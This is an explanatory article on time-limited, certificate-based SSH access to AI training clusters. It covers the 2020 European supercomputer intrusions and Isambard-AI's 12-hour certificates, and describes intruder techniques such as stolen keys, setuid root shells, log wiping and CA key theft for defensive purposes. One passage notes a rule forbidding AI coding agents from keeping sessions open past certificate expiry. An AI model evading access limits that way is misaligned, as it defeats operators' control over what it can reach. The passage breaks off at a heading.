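# Just-in-time, certificate-based and brokered access to training cluster nodes

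## How people log in to training nodes, and what a permanent account leaves open

Just-in-time, certificate-based and brokered access let people into a server without giving them a permanent account on it. Organizations use them on many kinds of servers, but they matter particularly on the clusters that train large AI models, because a person with a command line there may be able to alter the training or copy the model. A trained model consists of a large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), who adapted 60 standard US government security controls to high-performance computers, give protecting AI models as one reason to secure such machines.

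The older arrangement is standing access: permission to log in that stays in force until someone removes it.

### The parts of a training cluster

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a supercomputer into four zones, and commercial AI clusters are laid out in much the same way. Users connect to a login node, a server that faces the outside network, where they prepare files and start jobs. At CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU clusters, login nodes typically have no GPU. The training nodes, the servers with AI chips on which the model trains, sit behind the login node. Manuals usually call them compute nodes, and a cluster may have a handful or tens of thousands. Login nodes and training nodes share a storage system, which holds the training data and the checkpoints, copies of the model that the training program saves at intervals. Some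 operators keep checkpoints in a separate object store, as CoreWeave recommends.

The fourth zone consists of management servers, which run the scheduler and other programs. The scheduler decides which job runs on which nodes. Slurm and Kubernetes are two common schedulers, and operators often combine them. NVIDIA, for example, runs Slurm on top of Kubernetes on clusters with more than 1,000 GPU nodes and 8,000 GPUs.

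Google Cloud's *Slurm orchestration in Cluster Director* describes a layout in which the login nodes, like the training nodes, have access to the shared file systems. A person who wants the weights may therefore never need to use a training node. File permissions limit who can read the weights, but on most such systems each node's operating system enforces those permissions. Someone who becomes root on a node (root is the administrator account, which can read and change everything on a machine) may therefore be able to bypass them. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on configuration, root on one compute node may amount to root on all of them.

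### Why engineers want a shell, and how they get one

A researcher can submit a job and wait for the result without logging in to a training node, but needs to log in when a run slows down, hangs or produces numbers that make no sense. *How can I attach to a running Slurm job*, a help page from the German university FAU, describes the everyday case, in which the user opens a shell (a command line) on the node and runs one program to list the busy processes and another to see what the GPUs are doing. CoreWeave also has instructions for editing code directly on the node, so the user doesn't have to copy files back and forth.

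SSH (Secure Shell), the standard protocol for remote login, is one of several routes to that shell. FAU's command goes through Slurm. CoreWeave's *Connect to the Slurm login node* gives a Kubernetes command as the fallback for when SSH does not work, and that command opens a shell on the login node as root. *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2019) describes a web portal at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory where users can open a terminal in the browser that behaves very much like an SSH session. An operator who tightens only SSH leaves these other routes unchanged.

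### Key pairs and the authorized_keys file

SSH accepts passwords, but the MIT center has always required key pairs, and CoreWeave's clusters also use them. *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*, a 2015 guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes the procedure. The user generates two matching keys. The private key stays on the user's computer, and the public key goes into a file called authorized_keys in the user's account on the server. When the user logs in, the server first proves its identity, and the user's computer then signs a short message with the private key. *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that this message includes the user name and an identifier unique to the connection, so an eavesdropper could not reuse an old signature. The server checks the signature against the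 public keys in the file and, if one matches, logs the user in.

This exchange doesn't establish who is at the keyboard, so anyone who holds the private key gets in with all the rights of the account. An ordinary line in authorized_keys also has no end date, so it works until somebody deletes it.

Such lines pile up because adding one takes a minute, but to remove one, someone has to know that the key exists, which servers list it, and whether a nightly script still depends on it. NIST wrote that many organizations did not know how many keys they had set up or who held copies, and that some large enterprises had hundreds of thousands or even millions of keys for automated access. Those private keys are usually stored on disk unencrypted, since no one is present to type a passphrase. Rhea and Johnson write in *Public keys are not enough for SSH security* that forgotten private keys can survive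 in backups and on former employees' computers. They were announcing a product from their employer, Cloudflare, that replaces such keys, but NIST also lists backups among the places from which a thief might copy a key.

The keys themselves are seldom weak. Bäumer and colleagues collected 31.6 million public keys from three code-hosting sites and in January 2025 found fewer than 400 with the flaws they tested for: unsafely short length, poor random numbers, and shared or small factors. The problem is who holds the private keys, which tests on public keys can't reveal.

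Users of MIT's center once emailed their public keys to the support staff. Later they could log in to a web page with their home institution's account and edit their own authorized_keys file. Prout and colleagues tied the cluster account to that home account, so that it ends when the person leaves. A thief can still use a key copied from someone who stays.

As of December 2026, according to CoreWeave, training nodes in recent versions of its Slurm product accept SSH by default, and any user with a registered key can log in to any of them unless the operator adds a restriction. The restriction is a Slurm module that refuses an SSH login to a node where the user has no running job. Root can always log in, according to the *pam_slurm_adopt* documentation from SchedMD, Slurm's developer, and in CoreWeave's recommended setup the node skips the check if the module's file is missing. CoreWeave presents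 the module mainly as a way to stop people from using GPUs outside the scheduler's accounts. The two exceptions are reasonable for that purpose, but they leave gaps against an intruder.

The exposure window is the time during which someone could open or keep a session on a node with a stolen or misused credential. For a permanent key, it lasts from the theft until somebody deletes the key, which may never happen.

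### Controls that replace the permanent account

Four controls either shorten this window or limit what a person can do inside it.

- An SSH certificate is a user's public key with a signature from a certificate authority (CA), a service whose signing key the servers trust in place of a list of user keys. The certificate names the accounts it may open and the time at which it expires.
- An access broker is a service that checks the user, opens the connection to the node on the user's behalf, and can record the session.
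- Just-in-time access is permission that is absent by default and that the user requests for a limited time. Each such permission is a grant, with a holder, a scope and an end time.
- Multi-party authorization is a rule that a request takes effect only after at least one other authorized person approves it.

*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on practice at Google, treats second approvers, temporary access and proxy machines as separate tools that an organization may use alone or together. Vendors often bundle them, so they are easy to mistake for a single tool.

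A company might issue every engineer a fresh certificate each morning, good for all nodes until the evening. This is still standing access, because the engineers can always collect a new certificate when the old one expires. Another company might send all logins through a broker that records them, but let everyone on the staff list connect at any hour with a ten-year-old key. The Slurm module comes close to a just-in-time grant without a certificate or an approver, because the user logs in with a permanent key and gets permission for a node when their job starts there. Approval can also have no time limit. Barrett and colleagues note that the second person often approves something as broad as membership in a group with access to production systems. If the membership never lapses, that single approval has created standing access.

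Certificates also make access harder to audit. An auditor can read the authorized_keys files on a server to see which keys can log in to it. NIST objected in 2015 that a server that trusts a signing key has no such list, and that most organizations kept no systematic record of the certificates they had issued. The CA, rather than the server, then holds the information about who can get in, and much of the risk moves to the CA too.

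Barrett and colleagues add that any such system needs emergency (or "break-glass") access, a closely monitored way around the normal controls for when those controls fail.

### When access really ends

Rhea and Johnson report that Cloudflare's certificates are valid for two minutes, but that an SSH connection can last longer once it has started. The protocol sets no time limit, and Bäumer and colleagues write that a connection runs until one side closes it.

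The lifetimes of the credential, the grant, the session and any process started in it can therefore differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose an engineer has a grant from 10:00 to 11:00, collects a two-minute certificate at 10:30 and logs in. The certificate expires at 10:32. The grant ends at 11:00, after which the engineer can't get a new certificate. Unless some system cuts it off, the session lasts until the engineer closes the laptop at 18:00. A script that the engineer started at 10:40 to copy each new checkpoint to another machine keeps running until someone notices it.

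Whether a session ends with its grant depends on the system. The Slurm module attaches an SSH session to the user's job so that Slurm can clean up both together. In *pam_slurm_adopt*, an April 2026 post to the Slurm users' mailing list, an administrator reported that the connection stayed alive after the job had ended (Ratnasamy, 2026). A configuration mistake may explain this one report, but any operator can check in a minute by ending a job and seeing whether the shell still responds. Even where the cleanup works, the grant lasts as long as the job, and a large training run can hold its nodes for weeks.

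Closing the connection does not necessarily stop a user's processes either. CoreWeave advises users to run long sessions on the login node inside a program such as tmux, which keeps them running when the connection drops. This is sensible advice for honest users, but an intruder can use the same method to keep processes running after disconnecting.

Persistence is anything an intruder leaves behind that restores access or keeps acting after the session ends. The simplest form is an extra key in authorized_keys. NIST describes administrators adding such keys to get around a system that records privileged logins, and notes that the extra key may go unnoticed for years. Moving to certificates prevents this only if the servers also stop reading authorized_keys.

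### Who misuses access, and for what

An expiry time works well against an outsider who has only a stolen copy of a key file. A certificate found in last month's backup will have expired, but a permanent key from the same backup may open every server that still lists it, and each of those servers may hold keys to others.

An outsider who controls an engineer's laptop is much better placed. The engineer passes the identity check each morning and receives a new certificate, which the intruder can use immediately. The intruder can also type into a session that is already open. Short-lived certificates do not keep this intruder out, but they force the intruder to maintain access to the laptop instead of copying a key file and leaving, which gives defenders more chances to notice.

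Keeping the private key on a smartcard, which NIST recommends for people who log in interactively, prevents an intruder from copying the key but not from using it through the user's computer. For example, users who pass through one server to reach another, as they do on a cluster, can turn on an SSH feature called agent forwarding. It lets the first server request signatures from the user's computer, so an intruder who controls the login node can log in to training nodes as the user without holding the key. Bäumer and colleagues found two SSH clients that turn on agent forwarding by default.

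Barrett and colleagues count multi-party authorization, which requires a second approver, as a defense against the compromise of a single workstation. But they point out that if everyone uses the same kind of centrally managed computer, an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over the approver's as well.

The third adversary is an authorized person acting in bad faith. This person already has a valid account and a plausible reason to request access, and can request it again when a grant expires. Requiring a second person's consent is a larger obstacle, since it stops anyone from acting entirely alone. But someone who approves a shell approves whatever the other person later types into it. Recording the session offers limited protection because a knowledgeable insider can, in Barrett and colleagues' judgment, easily bypass many of the tools that log interactive sessions.

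Any of these three adversaries may attempt exfiltration or tampering. Exfiltration is copying data, here mainly model weights, out of the cluster without permission. Tampering is making an unauthorized change to a training run, its code, its data or its saved checkpoints. Editing a training script takes seconds, and the harm comes long after the person has logged out. Copying the weights takes time that depends on their size and the speed of the outgoing connection, so a deadline could in principle interrupt it, provided that the deadline also stops the session and any copying started from it. Evaluating any time-limited access system therefore means asking which of the three adversaries its shorter exposure window hinders, and whether it hinders them in tampering, exfiltration or both.

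## The 2020 break-ins at European supercomputing centres

In May 2020, the operators of about a dozen supercomputers in Germany, Britain and Switzerland shut out their users because intruders had logged in with stolen SSH credentials. The machines ran scientific simulations, but their layout was much like that of an AI training cluster. Many users held permanent keys, often to several centres.

### Four months from entry to discovery

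The earliest intrusion with a known date was on 9 January 2020, on NEMO, a cluster in Freiburg. According to The Cyber Post, its operators eventually counted seven attacks and told users that the intruders had used a stolen account. In The Cyber Post's version, that account already had root privileges, but DefenseMirror's *Supercomputers in Research Institutes across Germany, UK Hacked* (2020) says the intruders obtained root after logging in. The difference matters because someone who steals a root account doesn't need a software flaw to take over the machine.

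The centres recognized the wider attack only in May. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, traces the warning from the Jülich centre in Germany to the German office of Cray, a supercomputer manufacturer, then to Cray's British office and then to Edinburgh. Edinburgh ran ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer. Simpson, Whiting and colleagues (2020) write in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* that Cray's staff there found a trace of the exploit they had heard about. ARCHER went offline on 11 May, 123 days after the first known intrusion at Freiburg.

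Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, where the first warning arrived late that evening under a subject line that didn't suggest an emergency. By the next afternoon the team had found one account through which an intruder could have reached Balena, the university's cluster. At 18:04 that day the system administrator saw no sign that anyone had gained root access. At 14:40 the next day the administrator concluded that intruders had compromised the machine, and 47 minutes later told users that it was offline. The team later dated the start of the attack to 3 May, about ten days earlier.

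The outages lasted from nine days to about four months. The dates and conditions below come mainly from the operators: Simpson and colleagues for Edinburgh, Davenport for Bath, LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020) for the Leibniz centre near Munich, KIT (2020) for Karlsruhe, and the University of Duisburg-Essen's *IT security* for its own machine.

| Machine | Logins closed | Logins reopened | Conditions on return |
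|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 May | 21 May | New password and new SSH key, both required to log in |
| Balena, Bath | 13 May | 22 May | New university password for recent users |
| SuperMUC-NG, near Munich | 14 May | After 1 June | New password and key; access only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. |
| ForHLR II and bwUniCluster 2.0, Karlsruhe | 11 May | Mid-June | No SSH keys at first |
| magnitUDE, Duisburg-Essen | May | September | Restricted operation at first |

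SuperMUC-NG kept running jobs after its logins were closed, but users couldn't reach the results, and its workload fell. LRZ's *SuperMUC-NG Usage Report* (2021) puts use at 39.5% of capacity in May and 38.5% in June. The average for the other ten months of 2020 was about 85%. At that rate, the machine would have delivered about 200 million more core-hours over the two months (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour). The login outage is the obvious cause, though other factors may have contributed to the shortfall.

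### How one centre's keys opened the next

The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, analysed two incidents and published its findings on 15 May. WeLiveSecurity (2020) reported that the team could not confirm how the intruders had stolen the SSH credentials. The logins came from a university in Kraków and from two Chinese networks, one of them at a university in Shanghai. EGI considered all three victims too, so the addresses are weak evidence of who the intruders were.

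The most detailed public description of how the break-ins spread is an anonymous comment on the website Slashdot, which Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) reproduces. The commenter, who claimed to work in British supercomputing, wrote that the intruders logged in with private keys that had no passphrase, became root on some of the systems, searched them for more unprotected keys, and moved on. The comment also included two internet addresses that EGI listed two days later, which is a good reason to take it seriously.

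Davenport explains why an intruder would find so many keys. Researchers start on a small local cluster and work up to national machines, and the heaviest users hold accounts on as many as they can. They constantly copy data between these machines, which is faster with a private key stored on the cluster itself. SSH also keeps a known_hosts file, which lists the servers the user has connected to, and a configuration file that can give the user name and key for each. An intruder with root can read these files for every user and so find the next targets and the means to enter them.

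The next centre has little defense against this because its administrators hold only the user's public key. They can't tell whether the private key has a passphrase or which computers hold copies of it. TU Dresden's *Security Restrictions* calls direct SSH access between computing centres "the spreading vector" of the incident.

### Becoming root and staying root

A researcher's key opens only an ordinary account, so the intruders had to become root before they could read other people's files. How they did this is still not public. According to BornCity's *Many super Computers in Europe down after hack* (2020), Cado's co-founder named a known Linux flaw, CVE-2019-15666, to the press. But Cado's own analysis attributes that idea to the Slashdot commenter, who wrote only "possibly". Davenport thinks the intruders used a flaw that had no fix at the time, and said in June 2026 that people without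 access to classified information still didn't know what it was. Bath reopened Balena without knowing whether its updates had fixed the flaw.

The intruders left two files on the machines. The first, named .fonts, only opened a shell. It belonged to root and had a setting called setuid, which makes Linux run a program with its owner's rights, no matter who starts it. Only root can create such a file, so the intruders needed their exploit only once per machine. After that, anyone who knew about the file could become root by running it from any account. This gave the intruders limited persistence, because they still needed a working login to reach the file.

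The second file, .low, removed the intruders' traces from several logs. The intruders compiled both programs on the machines they entered, so a checksum (a digital fingerprint of a file) from one centre might not match the copy at another. When Bath received such checksums, Davenport told the team not to bother with them, because nobody has a legitimate reason to keep a setuid file called .fonts.

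### Cryptocurrency, and the limits of the evidence

At some sites the intruders mined Monero, a cryptocurrency that ordinary processors can mine. The Cyber Post reported that EGI found mining in both of its incidents, and that in one the mining ran only at night, probably to avoid notice. EGI wrote that the two cases "may or may not be correlated", as quoted by SecurityWeek. Cado thought they were, because both involved logins from the same computer in Kraków and a mining server from one case shared a security certificate with a Chinese machine that appeared in both.

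Mining doesn't explain every break-in. The University of Edinburgh denied that the ARCHER incident was related to mining, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Dieter Kranzlmüller, the director of LRZ, regarded both mining and espionage as unproven, and said staff would have noticed a jump in power consumption or a large transfer of data. Davenport suspects the mining was camouflage.

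Kranzlmüller also argued that stolen research data would be of little use to outsiders, since it is highly specialized and the scientists publish their results anyway. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI cluster, where a copy of the model weights is useful to whoever has it. An intruder who had root for weeks on a machine with access to the weights would have had time to copy them in portions too small to be noticed.

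The incident records establish that intruders used stolen SSH credentials to move between independent institutions and became root on several machines. The records are much weaker evidence that something did not happen, because the intruders edited the logs. A log without signs of theft proves little unless it was stored where they couldn't reach it. The records also can't be used to calculate how often permanent keys lead to break-ins, because nobody knows how many other clusters the intruders entered unnoticed. WeLiveSecurity (2021) described Kobalos, a different backdoor aimed at supercomputers, but could not say whether it was connected to the events of 2020.

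### What a 24-hour certificate would have changed

Suppose that every centre had accepted only SSH certificates valid for 24 hours, and that the servers had ignored authorized_keys.

A login stolen on 9 January would then have expired by 10 January. Intruders who searched a cluster's home directories would have found only the certificates that users had collected within the past day and left there. If the Slashdot account is right, the intruders relied on stored keys to spread from centre to centre, and certificates would have helped most against that spread. They would not have stopped it completely, because a researcher who moves data between two centres every day may leave a fresh certificate on the first one each time.

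Certificates would not have stopped theft from an infected machine in daily use, because the intruder can take each new certificate as it arrives. If the CA asks only for a password, an intruder who has recorded it can also obtain certificates without the researcher. Bath made users change their passwords because it couldn't rule out that someone had installed a program to capture them. Investigators never publicly established whether the first credentials came from forgotten files or infected computers, so it is unknown whether certificates would have prevented the first entry.

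The expiry time would not have stopped an attacker going from ordinary user to root, because that requires only one session. Faster software updates might have helped, if a fix existed. Bath updated Balena about once a year, because jobs ran for up to a week and clearing the machine of jobs could take more than a week.

The .fonts file would have survived on disk but been less useful, because the intruders had to log in before they could run it, and logging in would have required a valid certificate for some account on the machine. However, root can also reconfigure a server to accept an additional key or CA. The 2020 intruders had no need to do this while stolen keys kept working, but certificates would have given them a strong reason to. Mining programs already running would have continued.

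Certificates would also have made the cleanup easier. Edinburgh required every ARCHER user to reset a password and upload a new key, and self-service requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, then fell to 1,633 in June. With certificates, the stolen logins would have expired within a day unless the intruders had reached the CA or captured the passwords users gave it.

### New rules for logging in

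The centres, including some that had found no intruder, agreed that the old keys had to be revoked. VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) announced that the Belgian centres, where repeated checks had found nothing abnormal, would revoke every key that users had uploaded before that date. This removed the stolen keys, but the replacements were of the same kind.

The centres disagreed about how users should log in after the break-ins. In *Information* (2020), GWDG told users in Göttingen that its login servers would accept only keys. Karlsruhe refused keys, which broke the automated workflows that depended on them. Under either rule, a thief needs to steal only one secret. Edinburgh required both a key and a password, which gives more protection against someone who has found a key file, but an intruder who controls the user's computer can capture both.

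By August KIT again allowed keys for interactive use, but only in combination with a one-time password from an app or a small device, which users have to enter at most once an hour. A copied key file is then useless for most of the day, though it may still work in the hour after its owner enters a code, unless the system also checks where the connection comes from. Scripts can't enter codes, so KIT allowed separate keys without one, each limited to a single command that the operations team had to approve. These keys remain standing access, but a thief can use each one to run only that command.

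TU Dresden restricted the network instead. Users can connect only from the campus or through its VPN, and SSH connections out of the cluster can't leave the campus. The outgoing rule stops intruders from logging in to other centres directly from the cluster, but they could still copy the keys they find there and use them from elsewhere, as the logins from Kraków and Shanghai suggest. To block those logins, the other centre has to restrict incoming connections. Dresden also requires a passphrase on every private key, but Davenport points out that administrators can't check this.

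There is little evidence that these changes worked. Simpson and colleagues promised that Edinburgh would measure the effect of its changes, but no centre appears to have published such a measurement. Most centres changed several things at once, so even a clear fall in intrusions would not show which change caused it. The intruders may also have left on their own once the whole field was looking for them.

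British research-computing staff were already discussing shorter-lived credentials in May 2020. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020), from 26 May, list among the options SSH certificates and a service at the US centre NERSC that issues temporary keys. The measures that Edinburgh, Munich, Karlsruhe and Dresden announced after the attack did not include day-long keys.

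## Isambard-AI: expiring SSH certificates on an AI supercomputer

Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer for AI research, lets users in over SSH only with certificates that expire after 12 hours. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), part of the University of Bristol, runs the machine, which has 5,448 NVIDIA Grace-Hopper chips and must also serve the government's AI Safety Institute. In *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the login system. They had few older systems to keep running, so they could require certificates from the start.

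### One login from start to finish

A researcher first needs a place on a project. The project's leader invites researchers by email, and every project has an end date. Once a researcher has joined, each login takes six steps.

1. The researcher makes a key pair, or picks an existing one, and runs a small program called Clifton on a laptop.
2. Clifton opens a web page belonging to the identity broker, a service that accepts proof of identity from other organizations. Most researchers choose their own university there and sign in with their university account, through an academic login service called MyAccessID.
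3. The broker asks the project portal whether the researcher may log in, and receives a list of Linux accounts, one for each of the researcher's active projects.
4. The CA, a program called Conch, signs the researcher's public key together with those account names and an expiry time.
5. Clifton saves the certificate next to the private key. It can also write the SSH settings for each project.
6. The researcher types "ssh" and the project's alias. The connection passes through a bastion, a server that only relays SSH connections, to a login node, which checks the certificate and opens the account.

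The private key stays on the laptop, and nobody has to add anything to an authorized_keys file. Users have to sign in again each day they want to use the machine, according to BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*.

The identity broker confirms the user's identity but does not carry the connection, so it is not an access broker. The bastion only relays the connection, which is encrypted from the laptop to the login node, so it cannot read or record what the user types. Operators can update the bastion quickly. Alam and colleagues run several identical bastions from read-only disk images and can replace one while the others carry the traffic, whereas Bath had to clear its cluster of jobs before an update. Quick updates have become more important. When OpenSSH (2026) released version 10.5 in August, its developers said they would publish fixes more often because AI tools were finding many security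 bugs, and attackers could probably find the same ones. A serious bug in the SSH server could let someone in without a certificate.

If a project leader removes a researcher, or the university closes the researcher's account, the next request for a certificate fails. A certificate that the CA has already issued keeps working for up to 12 hours, unless staff block the user at the bastion. Because issuing certificates depends on other systems, a fault in one of them can lock out legitimate users, although refusing access is the safe way to fail. BriCS's *Archived issues* describes a fault, since resolved, in which the identity data lacked the list of projects and Clifton could not get a certificate.

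### Weak points before the CA signs

Clifton lets researchers use the same key with each day's new certificate. It looks for a key in the usual folder, and the researcher may have made that key years ago. Someone who copied the private key last month therefore needs only today's certificate to log in, and a certificate is not a secret. Clifton writes it to an ordinary file, and SSH clients send it to servers when they log in. Making a new key for every certificate would close this gap.

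NERSC, the American centre whose temporary keys British staff discussed in May 2020, does make a new key each time. Users enter a password and a one-time code, and its sshproxy service returns a new private key with a certificate valid for 24 hours by default. An old copy of the key is useless once its certificate expires, but NERSC's server has to send each new private key to the user's computer.

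Clifton can also show a QR code so that the researcher can sign in on a phone. *Conch-quering Federated Cloud SSH!* (Favaro-Bedford, 2025) explains how the company StackHPC set up the same software, and its instructions enable a standard method for approving a login on a second device. In a known attack on this method, an attacker starts the request on their own computer, with their own key, and sends the link to a researcher. If the researcher signs in and approves, the CA signs the attacker's key. A one-time code does not help, because the researcher has used the real university login page, but a clear warning on the approval page might help.

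BriCS also relies on each university to check the identities of its own people. MyAccessID draws on eduGAIN, a worldwide federation with more than 8,000 identity and service providers. Alam and colleagues say one of the main challenges is that eduGAIN lacks tools for judging how carefully each provider checks identities. An intruder who controls a university's login server could sign in as any of its researchers, and short-lived certificates would not help because the intruder could request a new one every day.

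### The fields of an SSH certificate

OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, has supported certificates since 2010. *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard by an OpenSSH developer, defines the certificate fields and gives a worked example, which the table follows.

| Field | Purpose | Miller's example |
|---|---|---|
| Key type | Kind of key | ECDSA, 256-bit |
| Nonce | Random bytes that make it harder to forge a certificate by finding another with the same digital fingerprint | 32 bytes |
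| Public key | The user's key | A point on an elliptic curve |
| Serial number | Lets staff find or block this certificate | 12345678901234567890 |
| Role | Whether it identifies a user or a server | User |
| Identifier | Readable label for the logs | josef.k@example.org |
| Principals | Names the certificate is good for, usually accounts | `josef.k` and `EXAMPLE\josef.k` |
| Valid after | Start time | 3 February 2011, 04:05:06 UTC |
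| Valid before | End time | 7 August 2039, 06:05:04 UTC |
| Critical options | Restrictions that the server must enforce | force-command: run only "execute" |
| Extensions | Features that the user may turn on | Terminal, startup script, and port, agent and graphics forwarding |
| Signature key | The CA's public key | An Ed25519 key |
| Signature | The CA's signature on all the other fields | An Ed25519 signature |

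(An empty field reserved for later use comes before the signature key.)

Miller's example is valid for 28 years, and the format allows certificates with no end date. The 12-hour limit at Isambard-AI exists only because the CA writes it into each certificate. Each principal is an account whose name combines the user's short name with a project's name, so a researcher on three projects has three accounts. Clifton's output lists all the projects a certificate covers, and someone who steals the certificate and its private key can log in to all of those accounts.

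Critical options in an SSH certificate restrict what the user can do, while most extensions grant permissions. A server must refuse a certificate that contains a critical option it does not recognize, but it ignores unrecognized extensions, so in both cases the user ends up with less access.

Miller defines three critical options for users:

- **source-address** lists the network addresses from which the certificate works. If the centres attacked in 2020 had used certificates tied to each researcher's campus, the intruders could not have used them directly from Kraków or Shanghai. Researchers also work from home and travel, which makes the option hard to apply to everyone.
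- **force-command** makes the server run one fixed command, whatever the user asks for. It suits a nightly script, much like the single-command keys that Karlsruhe allowed after the 2020 attacks.
- **verify-required** makes the server refuse a login unless the user has confirmed it on a hardware key, for example with a PIN or a fingerprint. An intruder on the user's laptop then cannot start new logins silently.

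In the table, force-command limits Miller's certificate to a single command, but the certificate's extensions also allow port forwarding, which lets the user's computer reach other machines through the server. In April, OpenSSH (2026) released version 10.3 and added a warning to the manual that the equivalent server setting does not turn off forwarding. A CA that issues certificates for scripts should leave out the forwarding extensions.

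### What the server checks

The server holds the CA's public key in a file that its configuration names under TrustedUserCAKeys. Miller requires it to verify the CA's signature before it makes any decision, and then lists the remaining checks in this order:

1. The certificate is well formed.
2. The server supports every critical option in it.
3. Its role is "user".
4. The current time lies between "valid after" and "valid before".
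5. The server accepts at least one of the principals for the account that the user wants to open.
6. The login satisfies the critical options, such as the list of source addresses.

As with an ordinary key, the user's computer also has to prove that it holds the private key, so a certificate is useless on its own.

In the simplest setup, the fifth check compares the certificate's principals with the account's name. Operators can also keep a file of accepted names on the server, and the certificate must then contain one of them, according to *SSHD_CONFIG(5)*, Void Linux's copy of the OpenSSH server manual. For example, an operator could open a shared training account only to certificates with the principal "training-oncall".

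In OpenSSH versions before 10.3, if a user's authorized_keys file included a CA with a list of accepted principals, even a certificate from that CA with no principals would open the account. The flaw never affected CAs listed under TrustedUserCAKeys, which is another reason to stop servers from reading authorized_keys.

A refused certificate can be a sign of theft, since an intruder may try a stolen one after it has expired. Such refusals are hard to investigate from the server's ordinary log. The log lines posted in *LogLevel INFO shows few details for Certificate invalid* (Noodén, 2025) gave the reason for each refusal, such as "expired", but not the account or certificate. A researcher who forgot to run Clifton in the morning would trigger the same line as an intruder.

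### Sessions that outlast the certificate

All these checks happen at login. SSH periodically changes its encryption keys during a long connection, but it does not check the user's certificate again. An open session can therefore outlast a 12-hour certificate, as it can with Cloudflare's two-minute certificates.

BriCS acknowledges this in its login guide, which forbids users to leave tmux or similar sessions running on the login nodes after they disconnect, because this would let them avoid renewing their credentials. Staff may end such sessions without warning. The guide also prohibits AI agents from getting around the certificate's time limit. A coding agent working overnight has a reason to keep a connection open, and its user may not realize that it has done so.

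The login nodes close a Bash shell after 24 hours without input. A user who logs in just before the certificate expires and then does nothing therefore keeps the shell until about 36 hours after the CA issued the certificate. Typing a command every day could keep the shell open much longer. The timeout may not apply to connections that never start a Bash shell, such as those that only copy files or forward ports.

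The user's own SSH software can extend access further. OpenSSH can send several sessions through one connection, and later sessions do not need a new login. In *Feature request*, a discussion on the OpenSSH developers' mailing list, a user who wanted automatic certificate renewal objected to renewing certificates just to join an open connection. Skipping renewal there is reasonable for convenience, but it means an intruder on the laptop can open new shells after the certificate has expired, as long as the first connection is still up.

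Two OpenSSH features reduce the problem. Since version 10.1, OpenSSH has removed a certificate from the user's key agent (the program that holds unlocked keys in memory) about five minutes after it expires. This prevents new logins with that copy but doesn't affect open sessions. The server's ChannelTimeout setting can also close inactive channels. Version 10.5 fixed a bug that made the server ignore this setting when an operator had applied it only to particular users, so operators who rely on it should check their version. Neither feature closes a busy session when its certificate expires, though some brokers, including Teleport, can.

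People outside the Isambard team can also stop access manually at the bastions, which carry all SSH traffic from users. They can cut off a particular user's connections or shut down the whole service, but someone has to notice a problem first, and programs the user has already started may keep running.

### Revocation lists and waiting for expiry

Revoking a certificate means telling servers to refuse it before its end time. In *OpenSSH certified keys*, a mailing-list exchange from March 2010, Denis Bider of the software company Bitvise asked whether OpenSSH was meant to be used only with very short-lived certificates, and if not, how people would revoke them. Sixteen years later, Miller's draft still defines no way to revoke certificates, but it recommends that servers have some way to block individual ones, which could be as simple as a list of serial numbers.

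OpenSSH servers can read such a list from a file, and since version 10.3 from several files. A list takes effect on a server as soon as it arrives, but it must reach every server that trusts the CA. A node that is switched off during the update may come back with the old list and accept the stolen certificate. If the file is missing or unreadable, OpenSSH refuses all logins with keys or certificates, which is safe but could lock everyone out of a cluster at once.

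Revocation also depends on someone knowing about the theft. The first known intrusion of the 2020 attacks went unrecognized for about four months, and a revocation list would have stayed empty during that time. A 12-hour certificate expires whether or not anyone has noticed the theft, so expiry protects better against undiscovered thefts. Once someone discovers a theft, a revocation list can block the certificate for its remaining hours. An operator with valuable weights needs both expiry and revocation, because twelve hours is long enough to copy a model or edit a training script.

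Blocking one serial number doesn't block the next certificate, so after a known theft staff also need to stop the CA from signing the same public key again and find out whether the thief has the user's university password. The server checks the revocation list only at login, so staff have to close any open sessions separately.

### If someone steals the signing key

Miller warns that anyone who holds the CA's private key can make certificates that every server trusting that CA will accept. A thief with this key can choose a certificate's accounts, extensions and end date, or leave the end date out. The thief doesn't need to sign in at a university, and the CA has no record of the forged certificate. A stolen permanent user key gives access to one user's accounts, but a thief with the signing key for Isambard-AI's user certificates could log in as any of its users, because the bastions accept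 connections from the whole internet.

Expiry times would not protect against an intruder who can forge certificates, and blocking serial numbers would achieve little because the intruder could invent new ones. Staff would have to replace the CA's public key on every server. Users would then only have to run Clifton again, as they already do every day, which is much easier than each replacing a permanent key. Staff could look for forged certificates by comparing the certificates servers accepted with those the CA issued, provided that the intruder had not altered either set of logs.

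Miller suggests keeping the signing key in a separate service or a hardware module, or keeping it offline except when someone needs it. Keeping it offline does not suit a CA that signs certificates all day. Websites avoid this problem with a chain of certificates, in which an offline key certifies a second key that does the daily signing. SSH certificates don't allow such chains, because a server must not accept a certificate as a CA. The key that the servers trust therefore has to be available whenever a user wants to log in.

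A hardware module prevents an intruder from copying the CA's key, but an intruder who controls the CA's software can still use the module to sign any certificate they like. Once staff regain control, the intruder can't forge more certificates, but existing forgeries work until they expire or staff block them. Limits inside the module on certificate lifetimes and account names would help, if the module supports them.

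Alam and colleagues run the CA in a private group of servers in a public cloud, separate from the supercomputer and not directly reachable from the internet. They do not say how they store its signing key. In Favaro-Bedford's instructions for StackHPC's installation, the administrator creates a signing key without a passphrase and saves it as a Kubernetes secret, a stored value that programs on the cluster can read. Anyone with permission to read that secret can copy the key. Bristol may well protect its key better. The risk is practical, since theft of signing keys was part of the July 2026 intrusions at Hugging Face and OpenAI.

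### How administrators get in

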